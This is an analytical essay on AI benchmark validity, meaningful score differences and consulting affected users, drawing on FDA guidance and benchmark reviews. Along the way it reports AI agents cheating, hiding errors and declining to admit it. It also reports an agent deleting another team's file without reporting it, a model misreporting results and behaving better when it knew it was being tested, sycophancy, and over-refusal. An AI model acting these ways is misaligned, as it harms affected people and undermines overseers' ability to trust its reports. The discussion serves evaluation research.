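Research on chatbots has mostly asked whether automatic rankings match human preferences. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that agreement fell sharply when the systems were close. For one automatic ranking, agreement was 25 points lower for pairs whose Chatbot Arena ratings differed by about 40, a gap at which the higher-rated system wins 55.7% of comparisons. This is a reason to distrust small gaps, but it doesn't show how large a gap has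 to be to matter to users.

*IKIWISI* (2025) compared users' ratings of vision-language models, which interpret images, with the models' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy. Apart from a model that answered at random, models with higher F1 scores tended to get higher ratings (R² = 0.83). A team could use such data to estimate how much the F1 score has to increase before ratings rise by one level.

Other thresholds are not based on users' perceptions. For example, *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) treats a spread of about 0.20 between the weakest and strongest models as "meaningful separation". This threshold helps find test items that distinguish between models. No published study appears to have derived a threshold for a chatbot benchmark from ratings by the people who would have to act on the chatbot's advice.

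Any such threshold would apply only to the grader that produced the scores. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a model judge and a human rater both scored cleaned-up computer code higher than the raw version, but the gap was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores. The comparison involved one rater and 20 pairs, and nobody knows whether the judge or the rater was more accurate. If the debt team found its 8-point threshold with human graders and then switched to a judge whose gaps were larger by the same factor, people would only just notice a 22-point lead. The team should have the judge rescore the replies from its study and recalculate the threshold.

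### Recall, starting level and individual thresholds

Patients may not accurately remember how they felt at the start of a trial. A patient who feels well today may report a large improvement whatever happened in between. FDA calls this present state bias, and some of the patients Murphy and colleagues interviewed in Bristol showed it. FDA still accepts ratings of change as anchors but considers them less useful when these errors are large.

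The debt study largely avoids the problem of comparing from memory because participants read both sets of replies in one session. But reading prepared replies isn't the same as getting advice when the rent is due. The team could instead have participants use each chatbot for a week, but participants would then have to compare the second chatbot with their memory of the first. The question about the next step would then be the better anchor, since participants could answer it on the day they got each reply.

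A threshold may also depend on a person's starting score. FDA gives the example of a measure on which the meaningful difference ranges from 2 to 8 points and is largest for patients who were least ill at the start. An effect of 9 points would then be meaningful for all patients, while an effect of 5 might matter only to the sicker ones. But FDA warns that simply grouping patients by their starting scores can make such a pattern appear where none exists. One reason is that patients who score unusually badly the first time tend to score better the next, even if their health hasn't changed.

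The same could be true of chatbots. An improvement from 90% to 95% halves the number of rubric points that a chatbot misses, while an improvement from 40% to 45% removes only a twelfth of them. Users might notice the first improvement more, or neither, because 90% was already good enough. Kocmi and colleagues raised the same question about BLEU but lacked the data to answer it. The debt team could repeat its study with two weak chatbots and two strong ones.

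The smallest difference people notice can also depend on whether the score rises or falls. The FDA asks companies to check whether the threshold is the same for getting worse as for getting better. When a developer updates a chatbot, people who relied on the old version may be more bothered by what they lose than pleased by what they gain.

Companies that commented on FDA's draft guidance wanted the agency to separate the different uses of a threshold. Craven (2023) reports in *Stakeholders want consistency, more examples in last FDA draft guidance* that AstraZeneca objected that "meaningful score difference" was a new term that could cover a change in one person, a change in a group and a difference between two groups. The company asked FDA to acknowledge that these could have different thresholds and require different methods.

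Researchers can compare the range with the average effect, or they can use a threshold to count the patients who changed by a meaningful amount, and the two methods can give different results. In the invented debt study, the average gap was about 4 points in B's favour, too small for most people to notice. Yet 43% of participants found B easier to act on, 25% found A easier and 32% saw no difference. The average was small partly because the two groups' preferences offset each other. The charity should therefore ask who preferred A. If they were mostly people who have trouble reading, it might offer both chatbots or ask B's developer for a plainer version.

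### Rare and severe harms

A difference in average score can be too small for people to notice and still include a disastrous change for a few of them. Suppose a new version of chatbot B gives the same advice as the old one on 199 of the 200 test messages. In the remaining message, the writer has a letter about a court hearing on their eviction, and the new version tells them they can ignore the letter. If the score on that message falls from 100% to zero, the average falls by half a point. With a threshold of 8 points, the team would conclude that people wouldn't notice the difference, but someone who followed the advice could lose their home.

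The FDA warns of a similar problem with endpoints that combine symptoms, hospital stays and deaths into one scale. A drug that relieves symptoms but kills some patients could show an overall benefit, and the usual analysis could hide the deaths.

Patients may not think the average is the right summary. At an FDA webinar in May 2023, the psychologist Arthur Stone described a study in which 32 patients with chronic pain, 20 clinicians and 20 researchers who run pain trials ranked seven ways of summarising a week of pain. Patients and clinicians preferred to use the worst pain, while the trial researchers preferred the average. The samples were small, and pain differs from debt advice, but the debt team should ask its own participants the same kind of question before it publishes only an average.

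For severe harms, the team needs a limit on how often they happen. It could list the errors that people in debt and debt advisers consider severe, set a maximum rate for each, and reject any chatbot that exceeds it, whatever its average score. A small set of messages can miss a rare error. A chatbot that makes a severe error 1.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 200 messages without one, so a test of that size with no severe errors would rule out only rates above about 1.5%, with about 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the team would need about 30,000 messages.

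The team can reduce that number by testing the situations where the error could happen. If 1% of users write about a court hearing, an error rate of 1% in those conversations amounts to one in 10,000 users overall. The team could rule out a higher rate with about 300 different messages about hearings, if the chatbot made no severe error on any of them. This works only if the error is confined to such conversations and the messages resemble what frightened tenants would write, so the team should base the messages on the cases of people who have been through a hearing.

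## How current benchmarks compare with the standard

Most published benchmarks define what they measure, but far fewer come with good evidence that the definition is the right one. The best figures are in *Measuring what Matters*, for which 29 experts read 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, searched titles and abstracts for keywords, and used a small language model to discard papers that clearly didn't qualify.

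### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested (of those with a definition) | 47.8% |
| The paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| The paper compares results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

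The first two rows imply that only about 41% of the benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522) had a stated definition that is widely accepted. The share is probably lower for alignment benchmarks, about 36 of the 445, since the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example of a quality with a disputed definition. These figures are approximate, because when a second reviewer read 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

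The reviewers also counted developers' own arguments for their benchmark towards the 53.4%, such as a claim that it captures users' intentions better, so the figure is less reassuring than it looks. The review reports that 31.2% of papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, but its detailed counts show that 119 of these benchmarks only seemed realistic to the reviewers. Only 23, about 5% of the total, made an actual comparison, for example between a model's score on medical exam questions and how well it supports doctors in practice.

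Developers wrote at least some of the items in 43.3% of the benchmarks. They reused items from other benchmarks in 42.6%, took items from exams and other existing sources in 38.2%, and used a language model to generate items in 31.2%. These figures add up to more than 100% because many benchmarks mix sources. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, developers relied entirely on whatever data was easy to get. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

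Reusing items saves time, but the new benchmark will have the same gaps as the old one. If the debt team had taken its questions from a financial literacy exam, its benchmark would have had many items on compound interest but none on what to do when a debt collector calls your workplace.

The reviewers thought that nearly all the papers made claims consistent with their own definitions (435 yes, 18 no), so most developers measure roughly what they said they would. The weakness is in how they decided what to measure. In 196 cases, the developers aimed to cover everything in their definition, which is COSMIN's criterion of comprehensiveness. But if the definition omits something important, a benchmark that covers all of it will still omit that thing.

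### Whether any review asked about affected people

The reviewers coded each paper's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims, but not whether affected people helped choose the content. The closest question they coded was whether a person would really use a model in the way the task assumes, and they answered it themselves.

An earlier review has a similar gap. In *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel, Hardy and colleagues judged 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices. They found large differences in quality, and most of the benchmarks neither reported statistical significance nor made their results easy to replicate. The list includes involving domain experts and describing use cases or user personas. But the debt team could invent a persona, such as Sandra, 43, who is behind on her council tax, without ever meeting anyone like her.

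*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large review and covers 210 safety benchmarks. Yu and colleagues urge developers to ask affected communities whether test scenarios reflect harms they experience, but don't report for how many of the 210 benchmarks developers did so.

No review gives the share of benchmarks whose developers consulted affected people. But Felkner, Chang and colleagues built *WinoQueer* (2023), a test of bias against LGBTQ+ people, from a survey of that community, and the Samiksha healthcare benchmarks also drew on community members. The practice is probably uncommon, or reviewers would have counted it.

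The 445-benchmark review is also limited because it includes no papers after 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It therefore can't show whether practice has improved since, or what AI companies do with the tests they cite in their own announcements.

### How safety benchmarks choose and score their content

Yu and colleagues define safety broadly, so the 210 benchmarks they coded include tests of bias, privacy and resistance to attack. They worked in batches until they reached saturation, after about 160 benchmarks, and then coded 50 more as a check.

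Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed, 170 (81%) tested only for risks that researchers already knew about, with triggers fixed in advance. Another 33 searched for new forms of an expected risk, for example by generating new attacks automatically. Five covered problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but that safety testers tend to overlook, and two looked for failures that nobody had anticipated.

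A benchmark can reasonably test known risks, just as a pain questionnaire asks about known symptoms, but its content validity depends on where the list of risks came from. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks (38%) based their definitions or measures on an established framework, external regulations, or societal standards. Even those sources may not reflect what affected people would say. For example, AIR 2024, which Yu and colleagues examine in detail, takes its risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. These are a sound basis for checking compliance, but people in debt had no direct say in any company's usage policy.

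The scoring is usually crude. In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a pass or fail rate, so a mildly rude reply can count as much as one that leads to someone losing their home. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on the developers' judgement or a language model's, or give no reason.

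Yu and colleagues also show how little a failure rate reveals about what users will encounter. They suggest multiplying it by how often the situation comes up:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real conversations of that kind.

On AIR 2024, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 80.6% of harmful requests about sexual content and 84.8% of those about violence and extremism. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content came up in 5.93% and violence or extremism in 0.79%. Multiplying the share of requests the model didn't refuse by how often each topic came up gives estimated failure rates of 0.194 × 5.93% ≈ 1.15% and 0.152 × 0.79% ≈ 0.12%. Users would see failures on sexual content almost ten times as often, even though the two refusal rates are similar. The people who donated those conversations may not be typical, so the ratio is more useful than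 either estimate.

Frequency still doesn't measure how bad each failure is. In a second example, Yu and colleagues estimate that a platform with 1,000 daily users might face copyright liability of about $10,000 a year. They multiply a benchmark's failure rate by the share of users who try to trick the model, the share of complaints that reach court, the number of queries and the typical award. The example shows why someone has to decide whose losses count. The estimate covers only what the platform would pay, so it leaves out the loss to an author whose work the chatbot copied but who never sued.

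In 143 of the benchmarks (68%), the model answers only a single message, so these benchmarks can't detect harms that build up over many turns. Most of the benchmarks (186, or 89%) also use a fixed set of test data. Yu and colleagues call the result a proxy for a proxy, because a set of prompts stands in for safety and a number, such as the refusal rate, stands in for how the model handles those prompts. They point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the two are related.

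### Five well-known measures

Averages can hide good practice, so it helps to look at individual measures. These five differ in age, purpose and method:

- *The helpful, honest and harmless evaluations.* Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described these in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wrote about 200 pairs of replies, and a model does well if it rates the better reply in each pair as more likely.
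- *Arena*, formerly Chatbot Arena. Visitors type any question, read replies from two unnamed chatbots and vote for one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues set out the method in *Chatbot Arena* (2024).
- *HealthBench.* For this 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points.
- *AILuminate.* MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, sends a chatbot thousands of hazardous prompts in 12 categories and grades it from "Poor" to "Excellent". Ghosh, Frase and colleagues describe version 1.0 in *AILuminate* (2025).
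- *The cheating test* in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of 17 safety benchmarks that the security company launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, cheated on ordinary work.

The table covers seven questions for each, one per main step of the medical practice. "Not done" means the published method has no place for the step. "Not reported" means the main published description doesn't mention the step, though the developers may have done it. For the tracker, "not on front page" means the answer isn't on its front page, which is as far as many readers will go.

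| Question | Helpful, honest, harmless (2021) | Arena | HealthBench | AILuminate 1.0 | Tracker's cheating test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the concept defined? | Loosely | Not done: each voter decides | Yes, as themes and aspects of quality | Yes, as 12 kinds of hazard | Yes, as three kinds of cheating |
| Is the use stated? | Partly: research on early assistants | Partly: ranking chatbots in general | Partly: health conversations, but no particular decision | Yes: general-purpose chatbots | Yes: safety standards and choosing models |
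| Did developers interview affected people? | Not reported | Not done: users vote | Not reported | Not reported | Not on front page |
| Did they show saturation? | Not reported | Not done | Not reported | Not reported | Not on front page |
| Did they test comprehension? | Not reported | Not reported | Partly: model grader checked against physicians | Partly: automatic graders checked against people | Not on front page |
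| Did they justify the scoring? | Not reported | Partly: statistics explained | Partly: physicians set the points | Partly: grades relative to reference models | Not on front page |
| Did they set a meaningful difference? | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Partly: grade bands, but not from users | Not on front page |

The answers are best in the top two rows and worst in the middle. All the developers except Arena's say something about what they are measuring, and all five give at least a general idea of what the scores are for. None reports interviewing the people concerned. Saturation requires interviews, so the fourth row adds little to the third, but in both rows readers have no evidence for judging whether something is missing.

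A COSMIN reviewer would rate many of these entries "indeterminate" rather than "insufficient". The difference matters for the developers' reputations, but less for a charity choosing a chatbot, because the charity can't rely on evidence that nobody has published.

### Who takes part, and at what stage

People outside the development team contributed to most of these measures, but usually either after someone else had decided what to measure or in a way that did not record their reasons.

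Arena gives users the most freedom, because they decide which reply is better and write the questions themselves, so no fixed set of questions can omit their concerns. But a vote doesn't record why someone preferred a reply, so a debt charity can't tell whether the winner was clearer, kinder or just longer. Users also vote before acting on the replies, so someone might prefer a reply that gives a helpline number and only later find that the number no longer works. And the voters may not resemble the people the charity serves. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and acknowledged that the votes measure helpfulness but not safety.

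The tracker draws on the public too. Gray Swan runs competitions in red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and uses the successful attacks in its tests. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and got past the models' safeguards 157,308 times (2.8% of attempts). These people are well qualified to explain how to break a chatbot, but their experience as attackers doesn't qualify them to say what a break would do to a victim.

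HealthBench's physicians have much more contact with the people affected. Some of their criteria concern whether a reply suits the reader, such as whether someone without medical training could follow it. In FDA's terms this is a proxy report, but a well-informed one, since physicians often see patients misunderstand instructions. OpenAI could check the physicians' judgments by showing a few hundred of the replies to patients and asking what they would do next, just as the debt team would check a model judge.

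MLCommons published AILuminate's predecessor, version 0.5, in 2024. It precisely defined its context of use as an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and it specified three personas: a typical user, a malicious user and a vulnerable user. This is better than assuming a single generic user, as many benchmarks do. But the paper describing the benchmark reports no interviews with vulnerable users, so the vulnerable persona reflects what the developers thought such a person would type.

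Version 1.0 includes "specialised advice", such as financial advice, as a hazard. A chatbot that refuses to discuss someone's rent gives no dangerous advice, so it does nothing wrong under this category. That is reasonable for a test of hazards, but the debt charity would be wrong to take a good grade to mean that people in arrears would get useful help.

### What the scores let a reader conclude

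AILuminate is the only one of the five benchmarks that converts its scores into grades with plain names. To be "Excellent", a chatbot must give violating replies to fewer than 0.1% of the prompts. The other grades depend on how it compares with reference models. A "Good" chatbot gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violating replies as the reference.

If the reference rate is 2%, chatbots with rates of 1.1% and 2.9% would both be graded "Good". Over a million replies to prompts like these, the first would give 11,000 violating replies and the second 29,000. The grades are easier to read than percentages and let a buyer see how a chatbot compares with others on the market, but they don't show whether the people exposed to the extra 18,000 replies would consider the difference small. If all chatbots improved, the meaning of a grade could also change once MLCommons updated its reference models.

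The cheating test's score is an average over scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. As with the debt benchmark, the average can hide a concentrated failure. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as an agent that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company could avoid the first agent's problem by keeping it away from one type of task, but could do little about the second's.

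Some gaps between agents are large enough to interpret without a study of which differences are meaningful to users. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so Astra is clearly preferable on this measure. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. Gray Swan lists GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%, and the people who use these agents might not notice or care about the 0.3-point difference between Sol and Astra.

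The oldest measure is the least precise because it has only about 50 pairs of replies for each quality. A model that picked the better reply in 43 of 50 pairs would score 86%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. A quick, rough test was a sensible choice for Askell and colleagues, who were studying early assistants in a laboratory.

### What experts contribute

The absence of interviews would matter less if experts could supply the same information. On some questions they can supply better information, as with the cheating test. Faisal describes an agent whose task was to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several programming teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The person who gave it the task would see plenty of free space and might well give it full marks.

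Counting this as a failure required access to the agent's actions and a definition of cheating. The tracker's definition covers tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Few users would come up with that list in an interview. The other team, who are affected non-users, could still say how much work they lost and whether a warning would have been enough to prevent the loss.

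Asking an AI agent about its own behavior isn't a substitute for expert inspection. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Even experts can miss a model's misreporting at first. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely in tests that the few cases looked like errors by the automatic graders. A closer look at the code showed that the model had misreported numbers that made a real difference to what its solutions did. A user who read only the model's explanation would have had no reason to doubt it.

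Experts also catch ordinary factual errors that users miss. Chiang and colleagues had experts judge some of the pairs of replies that Arena's users had judged. Users and experts agreed on 72% to 83% of them, while experts agreed with each other somewhat more often. The researchers attributed most of the gap to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

The experts in these examples mostly help establish what an agent did, whether a statement is true and how an attacker might behave. HealthBench and AILuminate also rely on experts to decide which qualities to measure and how much each should count, but their advantage over affected users is much smaller there. For example, a physician knows better than a patient which symptoms need an ambulance, but has to guess whether an accurate though frightening reply would make the patient put off calling one.

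### The developers' case for doing without interviews

Developers have good reason to build benchmarks as they do, because new models arrive quickly. The tracker's front page lists five model reports dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, and a company deciding whether to adopt one of those models can't wait months for interviews.

Medical outcome researchers interview patients once, when they build a questionnaire, and then use it in trial after trial. A benchmark team could do the same and run the finished test on each new model in hours. Delay is a strong argument against interviewing people about every new model, but a single round of interviews would delay only the first set of results. A team that needed results sooner could publish a provisional version and interview people while it was in use, as long as the score's name didn't overstate what the test measured in the meantime.

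Cost is a more serious objection for small academic teams, which made up a large part of the 445 papers. If 60 interviews cost $1,000 each, including recruitment, payment, transcription and coding, the total of $60,000 would be more than many research groups could spend on a single paper, but modest for a company. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes for 19 red-teaming competitions, or more than $50,000 per competition. At $60,000 per benchmark, interviews for all 17 of its benchmarks would also cost about $1 million, although several would need few interviews or none. Academic teams could share the expense by publishing anonymised transcripts and lists of concerns for others to reuse.

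A third argument is that benchmarks are useful largely because every model takes the same test. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own evaluations, and the tracker aims to bring independent results together in one place. If every user group had its own criteria, as the journalists in the "cookbook" workshop wanted, nobody could compare 78 models on one chart. If a test changed whenever new interviews produced a new concern, its earlier and later results would not be comparable either.

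Yu and colleagues recommend that developers keep every component of a benchmark fixed and documented so that others can reproduce the results, but also that they revise the benchmark with help from affected communities. Developers can do both if they release numbered versions and run some of the same models on the old and new ones. They already do this for technical reasons. The tracker's change log, for example, lists version 2.0 of a test for attacks hidden in the material that an agent reads.

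Keeping test items secret is harder to reconcile with the medical standard. Gray Swan keeps its items private so that they don't end up in training data, and *Measuring what Matters* likewise recommends holding some items back. If a model has seen the answers, its score is unreliable, however well the items reflect people's concerns. But outsiders can't judge whether the items are relevant or complete without reading them. Developers could publish the concerns the items cover, with the number of items for each, and let a small panel of affected people read the items in confidence.

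Secrecy doesn't fully protect the scores either. In one test environment, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The results come from a couple of days' work, peralice calls them very tentative, and most tests don't include such a line. Still, they suggest that a model could behave better in a private test than at work if it recognised the test. Interviewing users wouldn't solve that problem, so a developer with limited money might reasonably work on it before funding interviews.

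Finally, some measures don't need testimony from users, because they support only narrow claims about things users have no special knowledge of. Developers don't need to survey the public to know that a chatbot shouldn't help someone make a chemical weapon. Experts can decide which instructions would be dangerous, and testers can attack the safeguards to see whether they hold. A mathematics test can rely on mathematicians, and an engineer can check whether an update broke something by comparing the new version's scores with the old one's.

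The exemption is limited. The tracker gives the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds, and a developer could lower that number by making the model refuse most questions about chemistry. Farmers asking about pesticides and students asking about homework would then often go without answers. They are the best people to say how a refusal affects them, and a developer who advertised the low number as "safety" without asking them would be claiming more than the test measures.

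Developers can address much of this in a sentence or two. *Measuring what Matters* recommends that developers include its checklist as an appendix to each new benchmark and give a reason for every item they skipped. The checklist has no item about affected people, but a developer could add one. The entry for the chemical weapons benchmark might read "We interviewed no users, because this test measures only whether safeguards withstand attack." For the debt team's original benchmark, it would have had to read: "We interviewed nobody in debt, so the score shows how far a reply matches our own idea of helpful advice."

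## What asking users cannot establish

The debt team would learn a good deal from sixty interviews about what people in debt want from a chatbot, but the interviews would not protect the charity from every bad choice. People may like advice that harms them, and they can't report faults they can't see. Advice that suits someone in debt may hurt a partner or a landlord. And a benchmark with the right content may still fail to predict what happens when people use the chatbot.

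### When people like what harms them

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models by scoring their replies and making high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. For this update, the scores drew partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this probably increased the flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Before the release, the company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers, however, felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI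 released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had collected only users' approval and usage patterns, which don't show why they liked a reply or what they did next, so it had not necessarily listened to users too much. None of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for its models already discouraged it. Anyone could have found this omission by comparing the guidelines with the list of tests, without interviewing users.

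Later experiments suggest the problem is general. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. People who got sycophantic replies rated them 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also felt 25 to 62% more in the right, and were 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

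Flattery affected people's judgement least in the real conflicts, where its effects are also harder to call harmful. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), explains that the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments clearly show that flattery changed what people thought and intended, but the researchers didn't follow up with participants to see whether anyone lost a friend.

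In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different instructions to create four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement, told a second to flatter mildly and a third to flatter strongly, and left the ordinary version alone. They tested all four on published benchmarks, then had 200 people discuss contested policies, such as a four-day working week, with them.

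| Version | Correct answers after a user pushed back | Disputes in which it cleared both sides | Discussions that left the participant less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 24.6% | 3.6% |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | 40.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | 62.7% | 9.7% |

Participants rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, and the strongly flattering version 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the objective version than with any other. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks, so these ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers. People may also have disliked the objective version for sounding colder, rather than for contradicting them. In a second study, 198 people revised emails using the model's feedback, and which version they used made no detectable difference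 to the quality of the final emails.

Neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. A developer might therefore be able to teach a model to disagree tactfully, making it more accurate without losing approval. A friendlier tone may not be enough, though, because when Cheng and colleagues varied the warmth of the wording separately from its content, warmth made no significant difference to how people rated the replies.

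These results are strong evidence against using approval ratings, but much weaker evidence against using interviews. Some of the users Anthropic interviewed complained that AI was too agreeable. But people can object to flattery in general and still miss it in a particular reply. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". The debt team could learn from interviews that it should test for flattery, but it couldn't rely on people in debt to spot it.

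A team that overruled users whenever experts disagreed with them would again be guessing what helps. Someone may rate a comforting reply highly because it helped her open a letter from her landlord. The team could ask her a month later what she did, how it turned out and which reply she would want next time. If she knows what her other options were and still prefers the comforting reply, the team has little reason to call her preference a mistake.

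### Failures that users cannot see

One test Naveed and Fain used can detect flattery without asking anyone how a reply felt. They gave the model each side's account of 1,591 disputes separately and counted how often it told both people that they were not at fault. This is not always a mistake, since sometimes neither person is at fault. But all four versions of the model judged the same disputes, and the strongly flattering version absolved both people more than three times as often as the objective one.

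The debt team could do the same with a tenant's and a landlord's accounts of the same unpaid rent. Each would see only the chatbot's reply to their own account, so neither could report that it had agreed with both.

Users' reports can be misleading when a chatbot's errors are hard to notice. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's replies contain a serious error, and users notice and report one in five of these, so they report errors in 1% of replies. If an update raises the error rate to 8% but makes the errors more plausible, so that users notice and report only one in ten, reports will fall to 0.8% of replies even though the chatbot has become worse.

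A user cannot tell whether a system behaves differently when someone is testing it. To find that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told that it was in a benchmark, peralice had to compare what the model did in two sets of runs.

The table sorts the main alignment properties by what affected people can report about them.

| Property | What affected people can report | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
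| Clarity, tact and ease of acting on a reply | Nearly all of it | Whether the action was a wise one |
| Refusing too much | What they had to do without | Whether an answer would have endangered someone |
| Agreeing too readily | Advice they came to regret | Whether the system also agrees with the other side |
| Growing dependent or losing skills | Changes in their own habits | Tests of the skill over months |
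| Factual accuracy | Errors they later run into | Checks by experts |
| Equal treatment | How the system treated them | Matched messages that differ only in who is writing |
| Concealed errors and cheating | Damage that comes to light | Inspection of what the system did |
| Different behaviour under test | How it behaves in everyday use | Comparison of tests with everyday use |
| Resistance to attack | What a successful attack would cost them | Attempts by skilled attackers |

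Developers can rely mostly on users' testimony for measures of clarity and over-refusal. They have to base measures of concealed errors, behaviour under test and resistance to attack on expert analysis, because users can report very little about these.

Affected people can still provide useful information about these properties, because they know how a failure affects them and their complaints may be the first sign of one. OpenAI says that everyday use helps it spot subtle changes that its tests miss. Experts also miss problems. Before the April 2025 release, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during OpenAI's hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

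### People who never use the system, and people who disagree

A chatbot's advice can affect people who have never used it. In the experiments with imagined disputes, participants read a reply and then wrote a message to the other person. Of those whose reply didn't take their side, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a sycophantic one. If real disputes went the same way, one recipient in four would miss out on an apology or admission of fault because of flattery, and few of them would know that a chatbot was involved.

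The debt team can't recruit people like this through the chatbot's website, so it has to look for them by their situation. They couldn't describe the chatbot's replies, but partners, children, landlords and creditors can say what happens to them when someone in debt gets bad advice, or good advice that puts another bill first. Their interviews can show which concerns they share with people in debt, where they differ, and whether they differ about facts, wording or values.

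Asking users what a benchmark should measure doesn't settle whose view should govern when they disagree. Suppose a team is considering a rubric line that rewards a reply for suggesting that a tenant offer to pay off arrears in small instalments. In its interviews, 24 of 30 people in debt and 2 of 10 landlords want the line. The team plans to include any line with more than 50% support. Support is 65% if every person counts equally, which is enough to include the line, but exactly 50% if the two groups count equally, which is not.

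| Way of counting | Calculation | Support | Include the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people in debt count | 24 / 30 | 80% | Yes |
| Everyone interviewed counts equally | 26 / 40 | 65% | Yes |
| Each group counts equally | (80% + 20%) / 2 | 50% | No |
| Multiply the groups' support, as in the public constitution experiment | 0.8 × 0.2 | 16% | No |

Counting everyone equally makes the result depend on who was recruited. If the team had interviewed 10 people in debt and 30 landlords, and the share in favor within each group had stayed the same, support would have been 14 out of 40, or 35%. More interviews would make the percentages more precise, but the team couldn't use them to decide which way of counting is right, because that depends on whose interests ought to count and how much.

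Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their workshops on erasure. They did not give participants full authority over the definition, partly because researchers have to be able to apply it at scale. They also distinguished a well-specified definition from a legitimate one, meaning one that is accountable to people with different values. A definition can be precise and complete and still be one that the people it affects have good reason to reject.

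A team can avoid some of these conflicts by making a narrower claim. Patients have the main say on a pain questionnaire because the score is about how they feel. If the charity claims only that people in debt find a chatbot's replies easy to act on, landlords have no special standing to say what "easy" means. Landlords' interests still limit the advice, for example through a rule that the chatbot must not help a tenant lie about their income. The charity's trustees can set those limits and take responsibility for them.

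A developer that calls its chatbot "harmless" can't narrow the question this way, because the word covers harm to anyone. It can at least publish who disagreed with its definition, what they objected to and who made the final decision.

### When good scores do not bring good results

Even if everyone agreed on the content, the result would still depend on the person as well as the chatbot. A randomised study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, later published in *Nature Medicine*, compared language models working alone on medical scenarios with 1,298 members of the public using the same models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

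A simple model shows how such a large gap can arise. A user gets a good result only if they give the chatbot the key facts, the chatbot then gives the right advice, and they take it up:

P(good result) = P(gives the facts) × P(right advice, given the facts) × P(takes it up).

With invented shares of 60%, 95% and 60%, the result is 34%. A chatbot that never made a mistake would raise it only to 36%. If the chatbot instead asked better questions and 80% of users gave the key facts, the result would be 46%.

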